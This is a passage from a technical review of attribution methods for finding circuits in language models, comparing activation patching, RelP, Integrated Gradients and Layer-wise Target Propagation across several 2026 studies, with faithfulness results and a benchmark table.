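Researchers must choose a value to replace the component, and this choice can change its score. In the normalisation example, the same component scored −2.8 with one replacement value and −0.4 with another. Researchers also use zeros, averages over many prompts, or activations from a run with random noise added to the input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared zeros with averages when removing whole sets of heads and MLP blocks. The accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97, so the choice mattered little there. For sets of single neurons, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.86.

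The direction of the patch can change which components look important. Suppose the output is min(a, b), with both components at 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the other. Replacing either activation in the original run with its value from the other prompt lowers the output from 1 to 0, so both components look essential. Putting just one original activation into the other run leaves the output at 0, so neither seems to matter. For max(a, b), the results are reversed. Jafari and colleagues patched the original run, while Li and Subramani estimated the effect of patching in the opposite direction.

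Patching one component at a time has the same weakness as leave-one-out. Two heads that supply the same name can both score zero. Conversely, if one component acts entirely through another, patching either one produces the full effect, so adding their scores counts that effect twice.

A component's attribution score also depends on the metric used to measure the output. A head that raises the logits of "Anna" and "Tom" equally scores zero if the metric is the difference between the two logits, but not if it is the logit of "Anna" alone. A head that only lowers the logit of "Tom" changes the difference but scores zero on the logit of "Anna".

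A high correlation with activation patching therefore shows that RelP predicts the results of one particular experiment. RelP also misses whatever that experiment misses, except where its own errors happen to compensate.

### From scores to circuits

Researchers often use component scores to assemble a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for a behaviour. They keep the highest-scoring components, replace the activations of all the others with averages, and check how much of the behaviour is left:

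faithfulness = (L(circuit) − L(nothing)) / (L(model) − L(nothing))

"Nothing" here means the model with every component set to its average value. A perfect circuit scores 1. A second measure, completeness, applies the same formula to everything outside the circuit and should be close to 0.

Jafari and colleagues built circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M from the features of sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are additional networks that express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, in the hope that each feature has a clear meaning. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from Integrated Gradients with ten steps, and took a fraction of the computation. When the circuits were built from neurons instead of features, RelP's were somewhat more faithful than those from Integrated Gradients. With either method, about 100 features accounted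 for most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found much smaller neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, a model over 100 times as large. They scored the activations inside each MLP block instead of the block's outputs, and RelP needed only about 200 of these neurons for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP beat ten-step Integrated Gradients in almost every setting, though not for autoencoder features of the residual stream. These results from a second team support RelP, but they are not a fully independent test because Arora and colleagues developed the method at the same time as Jafari and colleagues.

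Arora and colleagues' version of RelP also differs from the original in holding attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does. Attention, normalisation and activation functions are then linear in the backward pass, and the half rule handles the gates. They call the result a replacement model, which gives the same output as the original model on one prompt but is much simpler to differentiate.

The attribution graphs that Anthropic published in 2025 have been cited as an earlier use of the same idea. An attribution graph is a diagram for a single prompt. Its nodes are internal features, and its arrows show how much each feature contributed to later ones. Anthropic takes the features from cross-layer transcoders, which are separately trained substitutes for the MLP blocks. The method resembles LRP in how it calculates contributions between features. If a replacement model holds attention weights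 and normalisation denominators constant, its scores equal those of CP-LRP, as they do for inputs.

Arora and colleagues repeated one of Anthropic's case studies without transcoders. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas and used RelP to identify 257 neurons. They read automatically generated descriptions of these neurons, selected 23, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The groups matched the categories Anthropic had found in a different model. They then strengthened or weakened each group. Intervening on five of the six changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made it name the capitals of other states. Intervening on the sixth, for the general idea of a state, did not change the top answer. The interventions are good evidence that these neurons matter, but the simplicity of the resulting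 diagram depends heavily on the manual selection of 23 neurons from the 257.

### Where RelP's advantage disappears

Arora and colleagues also ran RelP on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's across different circuit sizes. The components in this test are whole heads and MLP blocks, and lower scores are better. Averaged over five tasks on Llama 3.1, RelP and attribution patching both scored 0.08, compared with 0.10 for the better version based on Integrated Gradients and 0.74 for random scores. Arora and colleagues call RelP the best method on the benchmark, but it only tied with attribution patching here, and its figure comes from whichever RelP variant did best.

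Li and Subramani report a worse result for RelP. They compared it with a version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over five points between the two prompts, as Integrated Gradients does. They tested five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, science questions and indirect object identification. The two methods' scores for the same prompt had an average rank correlation of 0.36. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of the components that appeared in either circuit. The Integrated Gradients circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 56%.

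The researchers then removed each circuit and compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy after removing a random set of the same size. The average difference, as a share of the model's normal accuracy, was 0.56 for the Integrated Gradients circuits and 0.11 for RelP's. Removing RelP's circuits of heads and MLP blocks therefore did little more damage than removing random sets.

There are reasons not to take the gap at face value:

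- The Integrated Gradients circuits in the two Gemma 2 models consist almost entirely of MLP blocks, and Gemma 2 2B has only 26 of them. A circuit of about 20 components leaves too few for a random set of the same make-up, so the comparison may exaggerate the damage.
- Much of the damage wasn't specific to the task. Removing a task's own Integrated Gradients circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. For RelP, the difference was 5.4 points.
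- At the level of single neurons, the two methods were close. Their scores were 0.57 for Integrated Gradients and 0.52 for RelP on Gemma 2 2B, and 0.41 and 0.50 on its instruction-tuned version.

Even so, the study shows that a high correlation with activation patching on one task doesn't guarantee a useful circuit on others. Li and Subramani also used the version of RelP that treats attention weights as constant, which gives no credit to a component that acts only by changing where a later head attends. This may partly explain why the circuits were less useful on other tasks.

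### Layer-wise Target Propagation

*Layer-wise Target Propagation*, by Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), introduces LTP, a method that sends credit through the attention weights and needs no second prompt. LTP starts with the vector that the model uses to compute the target token's logit and passes it backwards through the layers. At each layer, this gives a direction in which changing the residual stream would raise the logit. A component's score is the product of its output and that direction, so one forward and one backward pass can score every head and neuron.

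LTP lets the user decide how to divide the signal among the paths through each layer. By default, an attention layer sends half through the values and a quarter each through the queries and keys, and a gated layer sends half through each factor. AttnLRP's rules produce the same shares, and LTP also takes its softmax rule from AttnLRP. The default version is therefore close to AttnLRP with scores for components. Jantsch and colleagues do not use AttnLRP or RelP as baselines.

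They ranked all heads and MLP neurons, then measured the probability of the right answer after keeping only the top-ranked ones and after removing only those. The table gives the difference between the two results, and higher scores are better. Scores can exceed 100 because removing components that lower the right answer's probability raises it above the original level. The tasks are recalling facts and indirect object identification (IOI).

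| Model | Task | Attribution patching | Heads ranked by size of activation | LTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 81.39 | 92.77 | 123.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | IOI | 84.39 | 92.92 | 86.87 |
| Llama-2-7B | Facts | 120.80 | 90.24 | 136.45 |
| Llama-2-7B | IOI | 76.30 | 90.86 | 127.16 |
| Qwen3-4B | Facts | 41.98 | 71.99 | 104.35 |
| Qwen3-4B | IOI | 32.25 | 82.45 | 54.91 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Facts | 51.69 | 70.04 | 187.56 |
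| Qwen2.5-32B | IOI | 54.06 | 76.43 | 126.85 |

LTP comes first in six of the eight rows. In the other two, it loses to a ranking based only on how strongly each head responds, without using the output. One of these is IOI on Llama-3.1-8B, contrary to the paper's claim that LTP has the highest total there. On GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had the better recovery scores on both tasks.

The shares have a large effect on the results. When Jantsch and colleagues sent the whole attention signal through the values, which amounts to holding the attention weights constant, the IOI score on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 87.74 to 29.14 (a random ranking scores about 6). This supports the suspicion that constant attention weights cause the method to miss important components. Sending 90% of the MLP signal through the gate instead of half raised the score to 153.37. Tuning the shares can therefore improve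 the score considerably, but as with γ in LRP, the best value for one task may be wrong for another.

Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that LTP misses heads that only suppress a rival answer, because it explains a single logit. They suggest explaining the difference between logits instead.

They also compared LTP directly with activation patching, using 200 IOI prompts and all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. The two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.80, and 14 of their top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation across all heads was only 0.39, which they attribute to the roughly 900 heads with hardly any effect, whose order is mostly noise. Among the heads that had an effect, the rank correlation was 0.905. On a set of questions about longer texts, LTP took 129 seconds and activation patching took 5,371. On short factual prompts, they took 5 and 15 seconds, so the speedup depends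 heavily on the task.

An estimate of this quality is good enough for shortlisting components to check by patching. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses RelP in this way to find the neurons behind a grammatical behaviour in Pythia-1B. All 18 neurons in the final circuit were among the top 35 under both RelP and Integrated Gradients. However, a shortlist has to be longer than the set of components sought. For example, the top 20 heads under LTP would have left out six of the 20 heads with the largest measured effects.
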